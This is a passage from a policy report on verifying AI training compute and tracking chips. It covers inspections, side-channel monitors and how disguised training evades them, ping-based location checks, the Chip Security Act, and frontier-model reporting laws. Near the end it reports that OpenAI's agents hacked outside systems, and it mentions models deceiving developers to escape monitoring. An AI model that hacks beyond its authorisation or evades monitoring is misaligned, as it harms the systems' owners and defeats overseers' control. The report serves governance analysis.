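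Even a small discrepancy matters at a large site. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the verifier can account for 95% of its work, the remaining 5% could conceal 5 × 10^24 operations, or 10^25 over two months. Power accounting therefore works much better for checking a high threshold than a low one.

### Inspectors, paperwork and informants

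Some verification could begin without new technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Records can support these inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest checking who owns a random sample of chips and where they are, from manufacture to destruction, and comparing the results with company accounts and suppliers' documents.

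The other source of information is the staff. A large training project involves hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of speaking up, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would, compared with 18% for a team of 20. A government hiding a violation would presumably choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, so the real chances are probably lower.

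To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues propose anonymous channels, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. They expect this layer to weaken as AI systems take over engineering work and projects need fewer people. National intelligence agencies provide another layer, the only one of the three that can work without the other side's cooperation.

Having several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each detect half of all violations would together detect 87.5%. But a violator can choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If a treaty's inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centers, a careful violator would build a hidden data center, and the treaty would be only 30% effective. Baker and colleagues conclude that violators could probably get around the technical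 layers until much more research is done on them. An agreement signed in the near future would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies, as nuclear agreements have done.

### Unregistered chips and scattered sites

Sampling cannot find a chip that isn't on the register. Shavit therefore wants governments to monitor the supply chain, so that nobody can assemble a large stock of untracked chips. The small number of advanced chip factories makes this feasible for new production, but the register would have to be very accurate. An error of half a percent in a register of 20.2 million chips is 101,000 chips, enough for the whole example cluster.

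Chips sold before the register existed are harder to include, since their owners may be unknown and their firmware takes no snapshots. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* urges governments to start tracking existing chips well before any treaty. It estimates that it would take two to five years to develop new chips with stronger security and for them to make up most of the stock. Remote location checks could help find chips that have left their declared sites, provided the chips' signing keys are secure.

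Baker and colleagues suggest a version of licensing that would make hidden chips less useful without giving a foreign power an off-switch. Each country would license its own chips from a few approved machines, and a foreign verifier would watch the requests but could not veto them. A country with an undeclared data center would then have to reveal it or let its licenses run out. This is an attractive compromise, but it works only on chips with a secure license check.

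Shavit's scheme can still detect training spread over many sites if the chips are registered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a secret run on 100,000 chips split among 20 data centers. Even if the split raised costs by 30%, a determined state could afford it. A treaty that covered only very large data centers would miss all 20 sites. But if the chips are on a register of a million, they make up a tenth of it wherever they are, and inspecting 22 registered chips at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

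The greater danger is many small sites full of unregistered chips, which would combine the two problems. According to the same report, a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it obtained them. The report recommends tracking chips over searching for buildings, though searching may still produce leads. For example, satellites couldn't see an underwater data center, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build one, and their employees could reveal it.

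### Telling training from ordinary use

Shavit's snapshots offer a simple way to distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model. Training changes the weights and ordinary use doesn't, so two snapshots taken a week apart should match unless the chips were training a model. Chips that run weather forecasts or other non-AI work have no weights in memory to compare, so the verifier needs another way to confirm what they were doing.

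Without snapshots, a verifier has to infer the type of work from outward signs. Two research teams trained classifiers to do this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current that a GPU drew and identified training with 97% accuracy, including for model families absent from the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, achieved 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. They used nine standard readings, such as temperature and memory use, that Nvidia chips already provide and a monitor can collect once a second without slowing the work.

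Both teams also tried disguising the training. The classifiers still worked against most disguises, but detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's worst case and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test brought Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rates back to at least 98%. A classifier trained on examples of cheating may not recognize a new kind.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It is trained only on recordings of the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained hidden training, under each of the five disguises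 Kimpson tried. On a separate day of testing, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, the shortest of which lasted five seconds, and usually did so within about three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for a single chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that raise alarms at the same time, as a large training run should cause. Kimpson tested only one chip, running a tiny model with 168 million parameters. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the test day included less than half an hour of answer generation and no prompt processing.

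An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record every kind of work it does, and a recording from a single day isn't enough. In one check, a monitor based on a few minutes of recordings wrongly flagged 29% of the same type of work when it was run on other days.

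Inspectors would notice some mistakes in these recordings but not others. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When the recordings included some training, the monitor classified training as normal and raised no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

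Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. A model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Writing the answers is the same kind of computation as serving customers. Generating synthetic data for a later training run raises a similar difficulty. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that compute can count toward a model's total, but the chips generating the data hold a finished model whose weights don't change, so neither snapshots nor current probes would identify this work as part of training.

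A verifier could restrict what the chips can do instead of trying to recognize training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests making operators prove that over 95% of their computation went to a specified task, which would leave less than 5% for secretly generating training material. It also proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that worked under such limits, unless AI systems greatly sped up the research.

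## Location verification and the US Chip Security Act

Sampling chips from a register works only if the chips are at their registered locations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the same problem with exports. It can license a sale to a data center in Malaysia, but it has few ways to find out whether the chips stay there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the agency has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

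The Chip Security Act would make exporters check where their chips are, and Congress may pass it in December 2026 as part of the annual defense bill. The best-known method it allows is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a message and calculates how far away the chip could be. Unlike an off-switch, location verification leaves the chip running and only gives officials a lead to investigate.

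### Chips that go missing

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

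Chip companies often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. These routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

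The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier chips Epoch AI has counted, and enough for four of the 100,000-chip clusters in the earlier examples if the chips are as fast as an H100 and someone can bring them together.

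Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explains that indictments and journalists' investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. For example, if the known schemes had moved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling undetected and 500,000 with 90% undetected.

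BIS currently relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and occasional visits to buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes much of the agency's difficulty to its extremely limited resources. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can reveal a smuggling route, but it can't locate the servers once someone unpacks them.

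### Timing a signed reply

A ping is a short message that asks for an immediate answer. The check needs a trusted server at a known place, which the bill calls a "landmark" server, and a chip with its own private key. It works roughly as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
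4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in the glass of an optical fiber. The signal has to go out and back, so

**maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply that takes 4 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 400 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every router on the way adds a small delay.

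A chip's owner can easily delay its reply, which makes the chip look farther from the server than it is, but can't make it look nearer. If a chip in Shenzhen answers through a computer in Singapore, the signal still has to reach Shenzhen and return. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close to the server, while a slow one may only be due to network congestion.

If the check didn't require a signature, the owner could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in place of the missing chip. An owner who extracts the chip's key can make that computer sign too, defeating the check for that chip. Whether a determined owner can extract the key from current chips is unsettled, as it was for the logs in Shavit's scheme.

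Signals can travel faster than 200 km per millisecond. Radio signals through air travel at nearly the speed of light, and stock traders already use microwave links to save time. A verifier worried about this would use the higher speed.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance by fiber | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km |
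| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

How precisely an export rule needs to locate a chip depends on the country. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's large southern island, so a server in Singapore can rule out Hainan if the chip replies in less than about 13 milliseconds, even if the signal travels by radio, which is faster than fiber. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, assuming the signal travels by fiber, and a legitimate data center across the city might not always reply that quickly. A second server helps because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must lie within both circles.

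The time the chip takes to sign its reply also enlarges the circle, because the server can't separate computing time from travel time. Ten milliseconds of signing would add 1,000 km to the radius. Designers can avoid most of this delay by having the chip prepare some secret bits beforehand, combine them with the ping in an instant reply, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, claims that timing is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls, and much harder to fake. A GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals, which an owner can imitate with a transmitter in the same room. IAPS also judges that a software-only version is feasible in the near future and relatively cheap. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation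 commentary that supports the bill, Dorsey (2026) reports at least one demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade location checks is to keep the chip off the internet. A missing reply therefore has to count as a failed check, for the same reason that an off-switch has to be a dead-man's switch. Someone must also know that the chip exists and is due to reply, so IAPS recommends combining the pings with a central register of chips.

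Chips also stop responding to location checks for legitimate reasons. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 1% of them were in storage, under repair or disconnected in a given week, officials would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to ask about. They would probably have to look for hundreds of one customer's chips that stopped responding at the same time, as those in a diverted shipment would.

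### CSET's comparison of five approaches

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

CSET judged each location verification method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means physical inspections or ping-based verification.

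To compare their costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Pings have the advantage because software can check every chip daily for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to the site, and the owner can ship the chips away the day after the visit.

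The result holds in every scenario, which supports the choice between the two methods but doesn't establish how well pings would work. That depends on how many smugglers could extract a key, for which there is little evidence. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise calls the limitations of ping-based verification serious. The method can produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise considers it unknowable how much smuggling it would deter. CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, because if a ping shows that a chip hasn't answered from Kuala Lumpur, someone still has to look for it in person.

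### From a boot lock to a defense bill

The idea was originally closer to an off-switch. In spring 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill that would have BIS track chips after sale. The bill would also keep chips from starting up without a valid export license, much like the firmware licensing described earlier.

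The bill that followed dropped the second part. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties, led by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, with Foster as co-lead, introduced their version on 15 May. The bill would have required chip makers to add location-verification technology to their chips before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Exporters would also have had to tell officials about credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

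Huizenga soon tried to pass the Act faster by attaching it to the annual defense authorization bill. Members of Congress often add other measures to this bill because it passes nearly every year. He drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) that would have added the Act, but the attempt failed. The Act returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the vote record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

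The committee's revision gave officials and companies longer deadlines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares it with the original text and suspects that pressure from the chip industry explains the change. Huizenga's June 2026 version for the new defense bill kept the longer deadlines but loosened some of the duties.

| Duty | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
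|---|---|---|---|
| Require security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Make companies report failed checks | Within 180 days | Within one year | Optional in the final rule |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
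| Require those stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The third row matters less than the second. Without a duty to report failed checks, an exporter might learn that a thousand chips had stopped responding and not tell the Commerce Department. The department could still request the information, but it would need to know when to ask.

In July 2026 leading senators prepared to include the Act in the Senate's defense bill, along with two other measures against China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

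The momentum came only partly from arguments about technology. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) links it to revelations about Huang's affair with a former executive of the company Megaspeed. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

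On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on it as soon as that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it, so the Act was not yet law.

### What exporters would have to do

Huizenga's amendment of 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) sets out the duties in detail, though negotiators may have changed some of them in the December bill. The amendment covers AI chips for data centers, and computers that contain them, when they are exported or resold abroad. It does not cover chips inside the United States. Manufacturers such as TSMC have no duties unless they also design the chips.

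The Commerce Department would start by assessing possible mechanisms, their costs and the incentives that might persuade companies to adopt them. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would fall in late July, late September and the end of December 2027. The 95 days between the last two deadlines would be a short time to collect and answer the industry's comments.

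Under the final rule, each covered chip would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". This means any country under an American arms embargo, which includes China, and any other that the department adds. The amendment allows four kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's site
- regular signed declarations by an American company or another reliable party that all the chips are accounted for
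- ping-based location verification through a trusted server, using software or firmware
- any other method that the department thinks gives significant confidence

The department can choose different methods for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could probably rely on declarations, as long as it kept continuous control of the chips. A little-known reseller in the same city might have to use pings. This seems a sensible way to limit the burden, although the law would not guarantee that anyone used pings.

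Rehman objects that audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows the date in advance can prepare for it, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. If chips had been smuggled out, the owner would have to fill the empty racks before the audit. Inspectors would be harder to fool if they checked each chip's identity electronically, using a signed reply from the chip, instead of counting boxes.

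Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and could require companies to supply the information. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Even a complete record would cover only part of the register that Shavit's sampling scheme requires, since the rules don't apply to chips inside the United States.

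The department could waive any of these requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would first have to conclude that its other export powers couldn't deal adequately with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

Stronger mechanisms would come later. The department would assess them within two years and then once a year for three more. Each assessment would include how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each method on a large scale. The department would then have up to two years to require any it found appropriate, so the first of them might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. If smuggling continued at the estimated rate of 450,000 chips in two years, another 225,000 would reach China before even the basic rule took effect.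 Like firmware licensing, the rule would do little about chips that smugglers had already delivered.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March text would cost the government only $12 million through 2031, because BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at $240,000 each a year. The estimate doesn't include what exporters would pay for security mechanisms, because they already need a license to export these chips and budget law doesn't count a new license condition as a mandate. CBO did find a small mandate on companies that don't need a license but would have to answer requests for information, and expects it to cost less than $214 million a year.

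### The kill-switch clause

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the Act could lead to an off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

The June amendment is weaker than that. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The same clause covers any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The Act itself therefore doesn't order a kill switch, but this clause doesn't prohibit the Commerce Department from requiring one. Another line in the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under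 export law.

Still, a department that tried to use those powers to demand an off-switch would have to explain why Congress had deliberately not required one. The clause is a real political obstacle to such a demand, but its legal force is doubtful. Congress could easily write a flat prohibition, which would answer Nvidia's objection better.

Under a related provision, the Act cannot mandate a location check that requires physical changes to the hardware. Pings would have to work through software or firmware, using keys that chips already contain. Checks could therefore start early, but the first generation would depend on how well existing chips protect those keys.

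### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

In a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", Nvidia treats all hidden or compulsory controls as a threat to security and compares them with the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency designed that chip to encrypt telephone calls, and the US government proposed it in 1993. Two government bodies would each have held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in.

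In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. Each call carried a block of data that let investigators find the chip's key, and a 16-bit checksum was meant to detect changes to the block. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't use the block to find the key. The chip found few buyers outside the government, which abandoned it within a few years.

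The comparison with the Clipper chip is weak on privacy. Clipper would have given the government access to what people said, whereas a ping shows only that a certain chip answered within a certain time. The government also wouldn't need to hold any chip's private key. The Action Fund argues on similar grounds that ping-based checks protect privacy and don't enable surveillance. That seems right for the ping itself, but a government list of who uses every exported chip is more sensitive.

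The comparison with the Clipper chip is stronger on engineering. Location verification requires extra code on the AI chip to answer outside messages, and a mistake in that code could give attackers a way into every chip that runs it. Some customers also keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, and would have to connect them or accept inspections instead. Blaze's discovery is also a warning for supporters of the Act, because he defeated the government's access and left the encryption intact. A compulsory location check could similarly work well for honest owners while smugglers got around it.

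Foreign customers might distrust the chips regardless of what the code does. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to question it about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A year later, when the Act seemed likely to enter the Senate's defense bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The embassy was responding to three bills together. Beijing would presumably object to any effective measure against smuggling, so its complaint is weak evidence of whether the Act is well designed. Doubts among buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would matter more to Nvidia's sales.

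Supporters answer that the checks would open markets. The Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers toward Chinese chips, and generous exports, which let more chips be diverted. If officials could verify locations, they could approve more sales. The argument is plausible, and it resembles the bargain that Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed for chips with security modules. But the June amendment only tells the Commerce Department to recommend any changes that would give exporters more flexibility. Companies would bear the cost of the checks first and might never get easier exports in return.

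### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions with him, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

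This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill. But other evidence suggests that the basic technique is feasible. Every H100 already contains the signing key that a ping requires. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

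The industry's doubts about scale and resistance to attack are more persuasive. A demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how millions of chips would behave behind company firewalls, or how often lawful ones would fail the check. It is also weak evidence that the check would withstand an owner with a laboratory and a reason to cheat. An early version could still be worthwhile, because smugglers who now only need to relabel crates would have to break into each chip or find a flaw that worked on all of them.

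### What a location leaves out

Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal what a chip is computing or who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which would return the same location ping whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

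The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible on a large scale, which is too strong if the aim is only to confirm every few days which country each chip is in. Its point about context is harder to answer, because a Chinese company that can't import Blackwell chips can rent them in Malaysia without moving any. That is why the December defense bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access.

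A chip's presence in China is not always evidence of a crime, either. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200s there, while the defense bill would ban exports of the newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. To interpret a ping from Shanghai, BIS would have to match the chip with its license and know whether the buyer named on the license still had the chip.

Location verification is only a starting point for enforcing limits on training. The owner of the example cluster could keep all 100,000 chips at their approved address, answer every ping within a millisecond, and still pass 10^26 operations on the 29th day without setting off an alarm.

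## Laws that make developers report large training runs

A simpler way for a government to learn about a training run is to require the developer to report it. The United States tried this by executive order in 2023. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws on large models, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the state laws. All of these measures use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover.

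These laws differ most in when developers must report. An authority that hears of a run beforehand can ask questions or object while the model is still unfinished. If it receives the first document on release day, the company may already have been using the model internally for months. The 2023 order and the EU law provide for early notice, but the state laws mostly don't.

### Executive Order 14110

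President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law requiring developers to report large training runs, so the order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. One section of the act lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial base. BIS, the export-control agency, already used that section to survey defense suppliers.

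The order applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected those weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

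Owners of large computing clusters had to separately report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples has exactly that peak. Officials could therefore have compared developers' reports of their training runs with a list of the clusters capable of running them.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, companies would have declared any covered training run or cluster purchase that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Willfully ignoring a demand under this part of the Defense Production Act is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company,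 but its executives might worry about the prison term.

Critics objected that Congress had not meant a law about defense supplies to support a permanent system of AI regulation. The more immediate weakness was that a later president could revoke the order. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting system, and BIS never issued a final rule. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates exceeded the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, came out the following month.

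The federal government has since gone back to asking developers to cooperate instead of requiring them to. In 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call.

### Two weeks' notice in the EU

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. The Act's preamble explains that companies can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate compute for large runs in advance. For most large runs, the two weeks should therefore start when the company settles its plans.

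The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts, because of the model's abilities or number of users. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also keep records of the compute, time and energy that training took.

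The Commission can also demand documents and, if these don't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or access. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

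These duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The law covers only developers that put their models on the EU market, so a company that trains a model in California and never offers it in the EU does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission also relies on developers' own estimates of their compute, which its guidelines allow to be off by up to 30%.

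### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. But it doesn't have to report the run when it starts. The first document about a particular model is the transparency report that the developer publishes when it releases the model.

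Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The state could learn about an unreleased model from these summaries, but a company can propose a different schedule, and a 29-day training run can start and finish between two summaries.

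New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026, which bring the law close to California's. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

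New York prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the state learns who might be training a large model, but not when, where or on what scale. The law allows the new office that receives these statements to consider further reporting requirements, so New York could probably require developers to report individual runs by regulation.

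Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the main civil penalties in both states apply only to large developers. Illinois has enacted a third law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### The first tests of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write. OpenAI disputed the accusation. According to Fortune (2026), the company has no definitive way to measure how long a model can work on its own, so it relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI was calling its own criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had not followed them. Because SB 53 enforces commitments that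 companies write themselves, it gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague.

The second test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into outside computer systems. SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident." Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but an ordinary break-in that injures nobody does not.

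California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore had to find out more by other means. He opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

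*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose how they work, and the state checks their claims. But Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and the OpenAI case supports that conclusion.

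### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

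The bill borrows much of its wording from the state laws. The table compares the main duties; BillTrack50 (2025) is the source for California's penalty.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
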